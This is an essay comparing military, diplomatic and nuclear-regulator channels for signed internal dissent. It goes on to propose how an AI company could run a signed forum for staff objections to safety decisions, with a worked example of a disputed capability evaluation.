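William Sims twice risked his career by signing a complaint. Around 1900, as a lieutenant on a ship in Asia, he wrote several reports on the Navy's poor gunnery. According to Bowdish, his captain and his fleet commander supported him, but the Navy's offices in Washington rejected his recommendations. Sims then wrote directly to President Theodore Roosevelt, who backed him. He later ran the Navy's target practice and greatly improved its shooting.

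In January 1920 Rear Admiral Sims, then president of the Naval War College, sent the Secretary of the Navy, Josephus Daniels, a letter headed "Certain naval lessons of the Great War". According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Post-War*, he accused the department of being unprepared for the war, constantly delaying decisions and interfering in operations overseas. The uproar led the Senate to investigate. Between March and May a subcommittee questioned Sims, Daniels and many other officers and officials, and its chairman asked many of them what they would change.

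Several senior officers rejected Sims's account and were furious that he had criticised the Navy in public. Many still agreed that military officers should have more control over operations and preparing the fleet for war. Some of their proposals, such as an inspector general's office, took decades to come about. Because Sims had signed his criticism, the senators could question him, and Daniels and the others could answer him.

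Sims wrote directly to his own superior, so his letter did not go through an editor, and the Senate later printed it with the testimony. With the war over, the Navy also had less to hide. Sims kept his post at the college until he retired in 1922. His case is a poor guide to what would happen to a less famous officer, because he had commanded the American naval forces in Europe. It probably also helped that Republicans controlled the Senate while Daniels was a Democrat.

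### Critiques after the Fleet Problems

Between 1923 and 1940 the Navy built criticism into its largest exercises, the Fleet Problems. The Tides of History describes them in a review of Albert Nofi's book on the subject. The Navy usually divided the fleet into two or more forces, one of which played an enemy such as Japan. Umpires decided who had hit whom. One ship could stand in for several, and the small carrier *Langley* often represented much larger ones that the Navy didn't yet have. Afterwards officers, sometimes hundreds of them, spent several days reviewing what had gone wrong and drawing up recommendations.

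A critique held just after a naval exercise is an easier setting for criticism than a journal. Everyone has just seen the same events, so a commander who lost can't easily deny it, and a junior officer can describe a mistake without having to prove that it happened. The discussion also stays inside the Navy, which mattered because the exercises included air raids on Pearl Harbor and the Panama Canal, and the Navy would not have wanted Japan to learn what the defenders had missed. Still, the critiques did not prevent the disaster of December 1941, which shows that an organisation can identify a weakness in an exercise and fail to correct it.

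The Navy revived the Fleet Problems in the 2010s, and Admiral Scott Swift, who then commanded the Pacific Fleet, described the results in *Proceedings* under his own name. Filipoff examined Swift's admissions in *The Navy's New Fleet Problem Experiments and Stunning Revelations of Military Failure*. Until about two years earlier, the fleet had not practised realistic battles against an opponent free to choose his own moves. The new exercises revealed "warfighting tasks that were critical to success that we could not execute with confidence." In one case the fleet had assumed it could carry out an important tactic it had never performed at sea.

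Swift did not name the tactic in the passages that Filipoff quotes. Readers learned that the Navy's way of certifying ships as ready for war was unreliable, but an enemy would have learned little about how to exploit this. Filipoff used the article to raise harder questions, such as how many senior leaders had ever commanded ships in realistic training. He also criticised Swift for not letting crews practise with weapons that were about to enter service. But Swift was one of the Navy's most senior officers, describing a problem he had begun to fix. A lieutenant who published the same thing three years earlier would have been accusing Swift's command of a failure it had not acknowledged.

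### The Army's online forums

In the early 2000s the Army supported online forums where soldiers could compare experiences with others in the same job. One of these, S3-XO.net, opened in May 2003 for operations officers (S3s) and executive officers (XOs), the majors and captains who plan a unit's operations and help its commander run it. *Assessing Army Professional Forums* (Cianciolo, Heiden and Prevou, 2006) evaluated the site for the Army. Its findings were rather unfavourable, and they are more credible because Prevou had helped to set up the site.

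Members had to give their full name and email address in their profiles. Each post showed its author's name, which readers could click to see the profile. The officers whom Cianciolo and colleagues interviewed wanted this information because they used an author's record to decide whether to trust the advice. But few people used the site. By April 2005 it had 2,215 members. About a third of them were officers the site was meant for, or about 3% of the estimated 23,545 officers in that group. Members had written 344 discussion posts in two years, or fewer than four a week, and 43% of the opening posts had received no reply.

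The names were probably not the main reason. The founders, most of them students at the Army's staff college, moved to new jobs soon after the launch, and no group of enthusiasts replaced them. In spring 2004 the Army shut the site for about two months over worries about the security of members' discussions. It reopened with an Army login, and participation recovered slowly. Operations and executive officers also work very long hours. CompanyCommand, a forum for more junior commanders, was busy on the same software.

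However, the majors who were meant to use the site compete with one another for a small number of command posts, and their work in their current jobs largely decides who gets them. An officer who admits to a failure on the site is therefore admitting it to his rivals. Cianciolo and colleagues thought this competition might make some officers reluctant to share what they knew.

The forum contained only one noticeably critical post, about the logistics computer system in Iraq. The software had replaced the poster's name with "purged user", as it did whenever the staff removed someone from the membership list. The staff removed people for routine reasons, but members didn't know that, and Cianciolo and colleagues feared that readers would think the Army had expelled the poster for complaining. If the staff corrected a post, the site displayed a notice of the change but no reason for it. Details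 like these can discourage criticism even when nobody intends to suppress it.

S3-XO.net accepted only unclassified material, including some that the Army restricted to official use. The staff relied on members and volunteer moderators to spot anything that should not be there. The lack of complaints shows that a private site with real names does not automatically produce frank criticism. It does not mean that the site failed, because the Army created it for practical help rather than dissent.

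### A classified journal

In August 2015 the Navy launched a journal for subjects too secret for *Proceedings*. The Navy Warfare Development Command's *Inaugural Issue of Advanced Warfighting Journal Launched* (2015) announced a quarterly with articles by experts from across the Navy. The command published the journal on a portal within the military's secret network, and readers had to request access. Articles could be classified up to secret and could include material that the United States does not share with foreigners.

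Authors sent their work to an address on the same network, so they did not have to remove classified details before an editor could read it. In principle, an officer could therefore publish a complaint together with the test results behind it. However, outside engineers, retired officers without access and most of the public could not read the work, so they could not correct a mistake or support the author.

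The command wanted the journal to encourage crews to discuss tactics. It chose electromagnetic warfare, a priority of the head of the Navy, as the theme of the first issue. In its announcement, the command invited expertise and did not mention disagreement. Because the contents are classified, outsiders cannot tell how much contributors criticised, how long the journal lasted or whether writing for it affected anyone's career.

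### The Harding Project

The Army has recently been trying to get more soldiers to write. In September 2023 General Randy George, its chief of staff, and two other senior leaders asked soldiers to share ideas beyond their own units. This led to the Harding Project, named after an officer who encouraged debate in the Army's infantry journal in the 1930s. *Professional Discourse Is Shaping the Force* (Deveraux, 2024) lists the project's four aims: to make the Army's journals easy to read online and on phones, open up their archives, give them more staff (including uniformed editors who compete for the posts), and use the journals in Army schools.

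Authors also receive some recognition. Each month the chief of staff chose three articles and sent their authors a coin and a personal note. In 2025, according to the Special Warfare Journal, he chose four articles of the year from 427 published on the Army branch journals' shared website. A coin costs very little, but it shows an author's commander that the Army's most senior officer approved of the article.

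Deveraux, an Army major, began writing in 2015 after telling his boss that the artillery's liaison teams had too few people. His boss challenged him to make the case in an article and offered to help. Most signed criticism probably gets into print this way, with the author raising a limited problem and a superior supporting him before publication. This works less well when the author's criticism is about that superior.

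The project appears to be the Army's closest recent equivalent to a signed forum on the service's weaknesses, although its main purpose is broader. Lieutenant Colonel Zachary Griffiths, who helped to launch it, wants the journals to provide "an outlet for thoughtful dissent". In Small Wars Journal's *Reviving the Pen, Strengthening the Army Profession* (2025), he argued that better websites would not be enough and that leaders must also accept reasonable risk on behalf of subordinates who write, even those who disagree with them. None of the project's four aims obliges commanders to do so. The number of articles does not measure dissent, since all 427 could in theory have praised existing policy.

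### How security review works

Most officers who write about military matters must show their work to a reviewer first. The Department of Defense's *Directive-type Memorandum 24-005* (2024) requires people writing in a private capacity to submit anything that contains official information and relates to national security, including blog posts, letters to the editor and fiction. They must also submit anything that a confidentiality agreement requires them to. The memorandum was due to expire on 8 November 2026, according to *DoW Issuances*, published by the renamed Department of War.

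Suppose a lieutenant wants to write that destroyer crews rarely practise defending against a large missile attack. She sends the complete article to her service's review office at least 15 working days before publication, along with her email address and phone number. She has to submit it herself, not through a lawyer or publisher, so the reviewers know who she is even if she plans to publish under a pseudonym.

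The reviewers may require her to remove classified information and anything else the law protects. They may also cut an unclassified fact if the department can describe a specific risk to national security. They might, for example, remove the number of missiles a crew can handle but leave in the claim that training is inadequate. Where possible, the main review office suggests alternative wording. The rules don't give reviewers the power to cut something because it is embarrassing, although the phrase "risk to national security" leaves some room for argument about which cuts are really for security.

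If she objects to a cut, she has 30 days to ask for reconsideration, and she can appeal. She must usually show that the government has already released or declassified the information; press reports of similar facts are not enough. The department may take longer than 15 days, and she cannot treat a lack of reply as permission. A long delay could make an article useless if the Navy is about to decide on the training she is criticising.

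In return, the department will not punish her if it later discovers a secret in the text the reviewers checked, provided she took part in good faith and made every change they required or recommended. This assurance covers only the disclosure of protected information, so it does not help her if her captain resents the article.

Work that stays inside a military college can avoid the process. In guidance that predates the 2024 rules, the Department of Defense told employees who were students that they had to submit assignments only if they intended to release them to the public. Officers can therefore write frankly for their teachers and classmates and decide later whether to go through the process to publish.

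| Forum | Who edits or runs it | Who may read it | How it protects secrets | What authors can expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proceedings* | A private institute's editors and Editorial Board | Anyone | Authors obtain security review where the rules require it | Replies in print; officers disagree about the risk of retaliation |
| Fleet Problem critiques | The Navy | Officers in the fleet | Discussion stays inside the Navy | A part in drawing up recommendations |
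| S3-XO.net | Army staff and volunteer moderators | Members with an Army login | Unclassified material only | Advice from peers, some of whom are rivals for promotion |
| *Advanced Warfighting Journal* | Navy Warfare Development Command | Approved users of the secret network | The network is separate from the public internet | Not publicly known |
| Army branch journals | Army editors, some of them in uniform | Anyone | Authors obtain security review where the rules require it | Coins, notes and awards for a few |

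### Yingling and Scheller

Superiors may not tolerate an article even if it has passed a security review. Macander (2021), in *How to Dissent Without Losing Your Career, or Your Republic*, compared two lieutenant colonels who publicly accused America's generals of failure. In 2007 Paul Yingling of the Army wrote that the generals had repeated the mistakes of Vietnam in Iraq. The Army did not reprimand him and later promoted him. Robert Gates, the Secretary of Defense, mentioned the article in a speech at West Point in which he encouraged "fearless, thoughtful, but loyal dissent."

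In August 2021, after an attack at Kabul airport killed 13 American service members, Stuart Scheller of the Marine Corps posted a video demanding that senior leaders accept responsibility for the withdrawal from Afghanistan. The Marine Corps immediately removed him from command and later ordered him to stop posting. He continued, and at one point urged his followers to burn down the system. A court-martial convicted him of several offences, including contempt towards officials and disobeying an order.

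The two men made similar complaints about accountability. Yingling wrote that a private who loses a rifle faces worse consequences than a general who loses a war. Scheller said that the services dismissed battalion commanders for much less than the defeat in Afghanistan. Macander, a serving Marine lieutenant colonel, therefore attributed the difference in their treatment mainly to how each man made his complaint.

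| | Yingling, 2007 | Scheller, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Where he published | *Armed Forces Journal*, after editing and peer review | Facebook and LinkedIn |
| How he identified himself | As a serving officer, with a disclaimer | In uniform, on video |
| Whom he blamed | The generals as a group | The defence secretary and two generals by name |
| Tone | Analytical, never using "I" or "me" | Personal and angry |
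| Political blame | Spread across several administrations | Mostly on decisions shortly before the withdrawal |
| Result | Promotion | Removal from command and a conviction |

Macander argued that Scheller's choice of Facebook would probably not have mattered if he had taken off his uniform and written more carefully. But posting there made it easier to publish while angry, and it attracted the wrong readers. Most commenters were civilians urging him on. Yingling's article went through editors before it reached the generals he criticised, and he later said it had caused the Army to rethink how it educated them.

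Her explanation is plausible, but the two cases differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most. Scheller spoke on the day of a national tragedy and repeatedly disobeyed an order. Yingling had a defence secretary who liked the idea of dissent, and a similar article might have gone badly for him under a different one.

The rule against naming people also has a drawback. Yingling avoided personal attacks by blaming an entire institution, so no particular general had to answer him. An officer who knows that one commander made a dangerous decision can't describe it usefully without making that commander identifiable. Sims's 1920 letter would not have fitted Macander's criteria well, because everyone understood it as an attack on Daniels, but it led to the fullest public answer that any of these critics received.

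### Pseudonyms and social media

Soldiers who don't trust the official channels can complain anonymously online. Since 2023 some have used Hots&Cots, an app created by an Army veteran, to post photographs and reviews of mouldy barracks and bad canteens. The Army can check such complaints by inspecting the room, and a soldier whose repair requests have gone unanswered can alert more senior people to the problem.

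Pseudonyms also appear in arguments about policy. The Washington Examiner's *Hegseth and the future of professional military education* described an exchange between two retired officers. One, writing as Cynical Publius, proposed ending civilian accreditation of the military's colleges and firing most of their civilian teachers. The other, Brad Duplessis, replied under his own name in *War on the Rocks*. The pseudonym kept readers from looking up Cynical Publius's career as they could Duplessis's.

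The Army's official social media pages could in principle let soldiers publicly raise minor complaints with their units. *Army orders mass shutdown of official social media accounts* (Sampson, 2026) reports that the Army greatly reduced the number of these pages in July 2026. The order covered the Army's own accounts and did not forbid soldiers to post elsewhere. It may lead them to use unofficial sites more.

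### Limits since 2025

American leaders have restricted officers' public speech before. In 1914 they feared offending Germany, and an executive order silenced Alfred Thayer Mahan, the country's most famous naval strategist. After the Second World War President Truman forbade officers to oppose his plan to unify the services. Merritt Edson, a Marine general and war hero, testified against it anyway and resigned so he could speak freely. By Bowdish's account, the Secretary of the Navy lifted the ban for naval officers six days after Edson testified to the House. The Marine Corps survived unification, though Edson's military career had ended.

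Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon has tightened control over several of the places where officers speak. In July 2025 it began vetting all outside speaking engagements. Its spokesman told Axios that the department did not want to lend its credibility to events that "run counter to the values of this administration." This test differs from security review, in which officials check only whether a text contains protected information. An officer could now be barred from giving a completely unclassified speech because of who invited him.

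In an October 2025 memo, Hegseth and his deputy ordered Pentagon officials, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to get permission before communicating with Congress. AP's *Hegseth changes policy on how Pentagon officials communicate with Congress* (2025) described the memo as part of a wider effort to control what the department tells outsiders. Federal law still forbids anyone to stop individual service members from lawfully contacting a member of Congress. But an official who wants to tell a committee about a weakness as part of his job now needs approval from an office that answers to Hegseth.

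In September 2025, according to NPR (2025), the Pentagon also told reporters to promise not to gather even unclassified information that officials had not authorised for release. Greene (2025) reported that a later version of the rules no longer required reporters to get approval before publishing unclassified material. Most Pentagon reporters still gave up their access to the building in October rather than accept the rules. Officers can still call reporters, but are less likely to meet them in the building. In August 2026 the department gave members of the Joint Staff lie-detector tests to find out who had leaked information, a step that the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth targets news outlets, leakers* (2026) called unprecedented.

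Officers are losing some of the places where they had time to write. The American Council on Education's *Military Education Partnerships Under Review* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had cut about 100 fellowships for senior officers at universities and think tanks. One criterion in the Pentagon's review was "public expressions in opposition of the Department", which apparently meant expressions by the host institutions. A university that wants to keep its military fellows may now be more careful about what it publishes.

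None of these measures forbids officers to submit articles to *Proceedings* or an Army journal, and the Harding Project continued through 2025. Proposals about tactics or equipment are probably still fairly safe, but criticism of a decision Hegseth made personally looks much riskier. Officers may also become controversial without meaning to. Rasmussen and Wilson (2026) argue in *Civil-Military Responsibility in the New Information Age* that new technology and political polarisation make this more likely, even for officers who have nothing to do with policy.

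The clearest conflict has been over *Stars and Stripes*, a newspaper for the armed forces that the Pentagon owns but that has had editorial independence since the 1990s. NPR's *Pentagon tightens controls over Stars and Stripes after calling it "woke"* (2026) reported on a memo of 9 March in which the Pentagon promised to preserve this independence. In the same memo, it told the paper to stop publishing several kinds of content and said that articles must be "consistent with good order and discipline". That phrase comes from military law, and some of the paper's reporters serve in the armed forces. The editor-in-chief, Erik Slavin, asked whether they could be prosecuted over a story the Pentagon disliked, and said he did not know. In October a judge declined to reinstate the paper's ombudsman, whose job had been to protect its independence, and a Defense Department official became acting publisher.

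## What a signed forum would require in an AI company

A signed forum lets staff criticise their employer's safety work under their own names, in front of readers who know enough to answer. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) does not create one, because the company's Compliance team handles escalated concerns privately. Anthropic comes closer by publishing named employees' reviews of its risk reports, but an engineer with other criticisms would need another outlet. The SAFE exchange that technology companies proposed in August 2026 would collect incident reports from organisations, not criticism from individuals. A company could also have an internal forum unknown to outsiders.

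### Six points of comparison

| | Military forums | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Independence of the editor | High at *Proceedings*, low at journals the services own | No editor; managers, lawyers and Compliance control the channels |
| Readership | Anyone, or only approved users of a secret network | Mostly colleagues; the public sees selected reviews |
| Screening of secrets | Written criteria, a time limit and an appeal | The employer's approval, usually on unpublished criteria |
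| Protection of the author's career | Depends on superiors; some authors receive awards | Promises against retaliation that are hard to enforce |
| Duty to reply | None | None at OpenAI; Anthropic's executives must receive some objections |
| Lasting record | Public archives | Chat logs and case files that the company controls |

An editor on the company's payroll would have to publish criticism of the people who set her salary. The U.S. Naval Institute largely avoids this problem because it has its own income. An AI company could hire an outside organisation to run the forum on a fixed contract, or let only the board dismiss the editor. Either arrangement would be less secure than the one at *Proceedings*, because the company would still be paying for the forum.

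If more people can read a post, they are likely to catch more mistakes, but more of them might misuse the information. The most useful readers at an AI company are probably researchers outside the author's team, who can follow the argument and had no part in the decision. Researchers at rival companies could contribute too, but they would learn how the model works.

Military authors know the rules for screening their work, but AI companies rarely publish theirs. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes four levels of disclosure for safety research and a procedure for ruling on hazardous details. A company could adopt something similar without publishing more than it does now, and its staff could then predict what a reviewer would remove.

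Neither kind of employer protects critics' careers well. Awards like the Army's help a little, but pay and promotion would help more. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) drew lessons for AI from disasters such as the Challenger explosion and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They recommended senior posts for safety staff and incentives for "curmudgeons", their word for habitual critics. Smart works at Google Research, so at least one person at a large AI company supports these recommendations.

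Nobody has to answer an article in *Proceedings*. The critiques after the Fleet Problems came closer to requiring a reply, because the commanders were in the room. OpenAI also does not promise to give reasons to staff who raise concerns. The lack of a required reply is the most serious gap for AI safety, because a company can leave an objection unanswered until after the release.

A reader can still look up the 2003 letter in which Ensign Van Schaik disagreed with a lieutenant. OpenAI's Compliance team tracks each concern, but the main policy does not say how long the team keeps the file. With a lasting record, a later team could find out that someone had predicted a failure and see how often a particular critic had been wrong.

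### Limits of the military comparison

Officers share ranks, schools and doctrine, so readers of a military journal can easily judge what an author is likely to know. AI staff come from many fields, and no professional body sets standards for their safety work. They may also be less used to checking one another's results. None of the ten AI alignment papers in Navaie's pilot sample cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim, though the sample is very small and only one person coded it. But AI researchers constantly argue in public, so a company forum would probably attract plenty of opinions and have more trouble settling disagreements.

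Most officers spend their whole military career in one service, where a grudge can hurt them at one promotion board after another. An AI researcher in demand can move to a competitor within weeks. This makes signing safer for her, though perhaps not for a junior colleague. But she, or the manager who has to reply to her, may also leave before the reply is due.

The greatest obstacle to copying *Proceedings* is that the Navy, unlike an AI company, is a public employer. It can admit that its crews were badly trained without losing customers, and Congress can question the admirals about it. A company that made a similar admission would help its rivals and anyone suing it, which is a good reason to begin with an internal forum. But a chief executive can set up a forum without waiting for a law or a general's approval, and could close it just as quickly.

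Equity also discourages criticism. An officer's pay stays the same when an article embarrasses the Navy, whereas an Anthropic engineer with shares could lose a lot of money. Anthropic went public in November 2026, so everyone there who read an objection serious enough to move the share price might have to stop trading. Listed companies already limit when staff can trade, so their lawyers could manage this, but they would probably want fewer people to read such objections.

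Competition makes a forum shared by several companies harder to run than one inside a single company. Staff would have to leave out most of what makes a criticism convincing, and the companies might worry about antitrust law. But the companies also face common dangers. A method of monitoring models that fails at one company may well fail at another, so a shared forum could work for criticism of safety methods even if staff could not discuss particular models there.

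A signed forum is also the wrong place to report wrongdoing. It is for disagreements between people who are all, as far as anyone knows, acting honestly. If a manager has falsified a test result, an employee should go to a lawyer, Compliance or a regulator. A forum cannot compel anyone to give evidence, the article would warn the manager, and signing it would usually give the employee less legal protection than reporting to an authority.

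### The State Department's Dissent Channel

American diplomats have had a formal right to an answer since the early 1970s. Berndt and Holzer, in *The State Department Dissent Channel*, trace this right to the Vietnam War. In November 1970, more than 50 Foreign Service officers signed a letter opposing the invasion of Cambodia. The letter leaked while they were still collecting signatures, and President Nixon called a senior official in the middle of the night to demand that the department fire the signers, but it did not.

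In February 1971 the State Department told officers they could submit dissenting statements, but it did not say who should respond. Its instructions that November still required no action. The chair of the Open Forum, an association of younger officers, objected and asked for an office that would distribute each dissent and answer it. The department created one in April 1972, so the duty to reply exists partly because staff insisted on it.

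According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017), any American citizen employed by the department or by USAID, the foreign aid agency, could send a message about policy through the channel. The State Department's earlier rules (1998) excluded contractors, retired staff and foreigners. In 2017 the department had about 50,400 locally employed staff abroad, twice as many as its Foreign Service and Civil Service combined, and most of them presumably could not use the channel.

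Suppose a diplomat thinks an arms sale will lead to a war. She writes a Dissent Channel message setting out her objection and an alternative, and her embassy transmits it to Washington. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2011), no supervisor, not even the ambassador, can stop or change it. She can include classified facts if she marks the message accordingly, and current State Department rules exempt these messages from the review required for staff's public statements.

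The Policy Planning Staff, which advises the Secretary of State, acknowledges a message within two working days. It sends copies to the Secretary and a few other senior people, and the sender can ask for a wider or narrower distribution. Within 30 to 60 working days, the staff must send a substantive reply, which the Open Forum has to clear. The Congressional Research Service mentions no right of appeal. The State Department keeps the message and the sender's name confidential, so the channel is closer to a confidential report than to a signed forum. In 2018, after a freedom of information request, the department declassified many older messages, all of which are now at least 35 years old.

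Staff sent an average of almost nine messages a year between 1972 and 2017, and the number depended partly on who was in power. Berndt and Holzer give 1977, under President Carter, as the record year, with 33 messages. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service* counted 28 in 1977 but only five in a year under President Reagan, when many officers said they were afraid to use the channel. As far as these accounts show, the rules against retaliation had not changed much, so the leadership's attitude probably mattered more.

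The messages seldom seem to change policy. In 1971 Archer Blood, the consul general in Dhaka, sent a telegram in which his staff urged the United States to act against mass killings in what is now Bangladesh. President Nixon kept his policy, and his administration pressed for Blood's reassignment to Washington. The Congressional Research Service thought only one message had made a difference, a 1992 message about Bosnia that someone leaked. Berndt and Holzer argue that dissents often lead to a policy review or a change of timing. That is plausible, but the recent examples are still classified, and Holzer used to oversee the channel.

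Leaks have become harder to prevent as messages have gained more signatories. In 2016, 51 diplomats signed a message about Syria, and in 2017 nearly 1,000 reportedly signed one against President Trump's first travel ban after circulating it electronically. Both leaked. A message with 1,000 signatories is in practice an open letter that no office could have kept secret. Berndt and Holzer warn that leaks turn the channel into a political weapon that critics or officials can use against each other.

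Even the duty to reply depends on leaders taking it seriously. In 2025 ten officers received an award from their professional association for a message opposing the dismantling of USAID. One of them, Andrea Capellán, told The Foreign Service Journal (2026) that the Secretary of State had publicly denied the message existed. The journal credited the message with prompting questions from Congress, but USAID closed anyway.

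### Differing professional opinions at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, gives its staff a fuller hearing. An engineer who disagrees with a draft can use the "non-concurrence process". Once the agency has settled its position, she can file a "differing professional opinion". The NRC's directive (NRC, 2023) describes how this second procedure worked until recently.

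Contractors and nearly all employees can file an opinion. The engineer normally has to discuss the problem with managers first. She then fills in a form, stating the agency's position, her alternative and what could happen if the agency rejects it. The procedure does not accept anonymous opinions, but a manager can submit one for someone who wants nobody else to know her name. Allegations of fraud or misconduct go to the inspector general.

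The agency allowed itself ten business days to screen the form, ten to try to settle the matter informally and ten to appoint a panel. The panel normally has three members, one chosen from a list the engineer can supply. None should have authority over her, and if possible none should have helped write the position she disputes. The panel and the engineer first agree on a written summary of her concerns, which makes it harder for the panel to substitute an easier question. The panel must ignore her motives and qualifications, which is unusual for a procedure that uses names, since journal readers would want to know both.

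The panel had 75 business days to report, and a senior manager then had 30 to decide. The whole process was meant to take 135 business days, or more than six months. The manager must explain the decision clearly enough for an independent reader to follow, but does not have to accept the panel's advice. The main weakness is that this manager normally runs the office that produced the disputed document.

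An employee who is still dissatisfied can appeal within 15 business days to the agency's executive director or, for some offices, to the commissioners, but contractors cannot appeal. The target for deciding an appeal was 77 business days. In the meantime, the employee has to keep doing the work she disagrees with. The agency keeps the file for 30 years and lists closed cases on an internal website. She can ask for a public version, with or without her name, but the manager who decided the case also decides what to release.

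Staff use the two procedures at most about ten times a year, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). The NRC often missed its own deadlines. In March 2026, under pressure from Congress and the White House to license reactors faster, it cut the target for reviewing differing professional opinions to 11 to 21 business days. It now ranks each case by its importance to safety and frees the reviewers from other work. Mike King, the executive director, said the reviews would be just as thorough. The NRC had tested the new approach on only two cases, both non-concurrences, which took an average of 7.5 days. A difficult technical dispute might need longer, but a six-month review would be useless to an AI company that releases a new model every few months.

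Filing has not always been safe. NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) released an internal study of retaliation. In a 2015 survey, about a third of employees thought using either procedure damaged a career, and about half did not know. About 15% said they would not use them, and most of that group feared the consequences. In 2010, the inspector general confirmed that several people had received lower performance ratings just after filing non-concurrences, but could not show that the filings caused them.

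*NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, notes that everyone who had filed a differing professional opinion and answered a 2016 survey reported some negative consequence. The NRC blacked out the number of respondents because it was so small, and the group claimed only that there was at least one. But across the agency, the share of staff who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015.

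*Stifling Dissent*, a report by POGO, a group that investigates the US government, reviewed dissent channels at six agencies. Many employees called the channels a waste of time and said they feared retaliation, though some who had used them reported no retaliation. POGO found few public cases in which a dissent had led to change. An AI company that copied these procedures should therefore expect them to produce better explanations of its decisions, but to change those decisions only occasionally.

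### A design for one company

A frontier developer could combine the NRC's panel with the readership of an internal journal. Time limits in the invented design below are in working days, except the last, which is in calendar days.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Signed objection to one decision | Any employee or contractor | None |
| Full copy to the board's safety committee | The forum's editor | Same day |
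| Security review | A reviewer outside the author's chain of command | 2 days |
| Signed written reply | The person who made the decision | 5 days from filing |
| Panel, if the author asks for one | Three people with no part in the decision, one from the author's list | 10 days |
| Final decision, with reasons | The board's safety committee | 2 days |
| Public version of the objection and reply | The editor, with an outside reader who has seen the full text | 90 calendar days |

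The security reviewer prepares a version of the objection for staff and gives a reason for every cut. The reviewer can remove a fact that would help an attacker or a rival, but not an opinion about whether the testing was good enough. If the reviewer misses the deadline, the objection goes to everyone already cleared to work on the project. A missed deadline does not allow anyone to publish the objection outside the company.

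Filing an objection does not stop a release, because then any employee could delay a product by writing a page. But a chief executive who wants to go ahead before the final decision has to sign a statement explaining why, which goes into the file. For 18 months after an employee files, someone outside the employee's chain of command checks their performance reviews and any change in their duties. The NRC's experience with lowered ratings suggests that these checks would be worthwhile.

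AI researchers and staff have already proposed several of these parts. Barkett and colleagues want written answers to documented objections and a separate chain of command to receive them. *A Right to Warn* asks for a culture of open criticism in which staff protect trade secrets. Navaie's ladder could guide the security reviewer. The incentives Kroll and colleagues recommend could reward a good objection even when it fails.

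The procedure would probably not take much time. The State Department has received about one message a year for every 2,800 of its Foreign Service and Civil Service staff, based on its size in 2017. At that rate, a developer with 5,000 employees would get about two a year. AI staff may send messages more often than diplomats do, but even about 20 a year would be manageable.

### One disputed evaluation

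Suppose the tester from the earlier examples works at this company, and her team lead stopped the fifteen-day hacking evaluation on the fourth day, after 40 of its 60 tasks. The model had solved three of those 40. If it solves six of the 60, the company has to add safeguards before the release, which is 14 working days away.

She files a signed objection with the log attached, and the board's safety committee receives it that afternoon. The log describes two unfixed software flaws. Two days later the security reviewer removes those descriptions from the staff version and leaves everything else.

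The team lead replies on the fifth day that, at the same success rate, the model would solve four or five of the 60 tasks, so the 20 missing tasks were unlikely to change the result. This is a reasonable argument, but the tester points out that the missing tasks were the longest and that the new model has improved most on long tasks. A colleague from another team, who has no stake in the release, comments that she saw the same improvement in her own tests. She would not have known about the dispute if the tester had written only to Compliance.

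The tester asks for a panel, which decides to run five of the missing tasks. The model solves two of them, so it has now solved five of 45, one short of the threshold. The committee orders the company to run the remaining 15 tasks, which delays the release by eight days. The model solves none of them, and the company releases it without the extra safeguards.

The team lead was right about the total but, as the tester had said, he could not have known it. The company lost eight days, but it learned that its next model would probably cross the threshold. The public version, released three months later, states that the company stopped a hacking evaluation after two-thirds of the tasks, that an employee objected, and that the full test supported the release. It leaves out the tasks and the software flaws, and marks each omission. The tester could have left her name out too, but chose to keep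 it.

### Objections

Company lawyers would probably worry most about lawsuits. In an American case each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a signed warning that came before an accident would be excellent evidence for the victims. But they could obtain the same warning just as easily from an email or a chat channel, where it might have no reply beside it. A file could help the company if it showed that experts examined the concern and gave good reasons, but not if it showed that the company ignored the panel, and no design can fix that without hiding the truth. Government agencies are a limited precedent here because they are generally harder to sue for damages.

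Some objections would leak, because the forum would have far more readers than a Compliance inbox. The State Department could not keep a secret among 1,000 signatories. The company can keep the most dangerous details in a file that only the panel and the board see. A fixed publication date may also help. An employee who knows the public will read the objection in three months has less reason to send it to a journalist today, unless they think three months is too long.

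Managers might fear that staff would write for an audience, perhaps to build a reputation before resigning. Limiting each objection to one decision and requiring an alternative would discourage this. The NRC also refuses to reopen an issue without significant new information. The company, in turn, could use the forum just to look open to dissent. According to Berndt and Holzer, some critics see the Dissent Channel as a way for senior officials to look open-minded. Publishing how many objections the company received, how many it answered on time and how many changed a decision would make this harder.

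Staff may also feel pressure to sign. If 40 of the 50 people in a department support an objection, the other ten could look disloyal to their colleagues, and once a forum exists, a manager might dismiss an unsigned concern as cowardly. The forum could let only the two or three people who know the evidence best sign each objection, and not show how many others support it. The company would still need its confidential and anonymous channels, because an employee whose visa depends on her job may have good reason not to sign.
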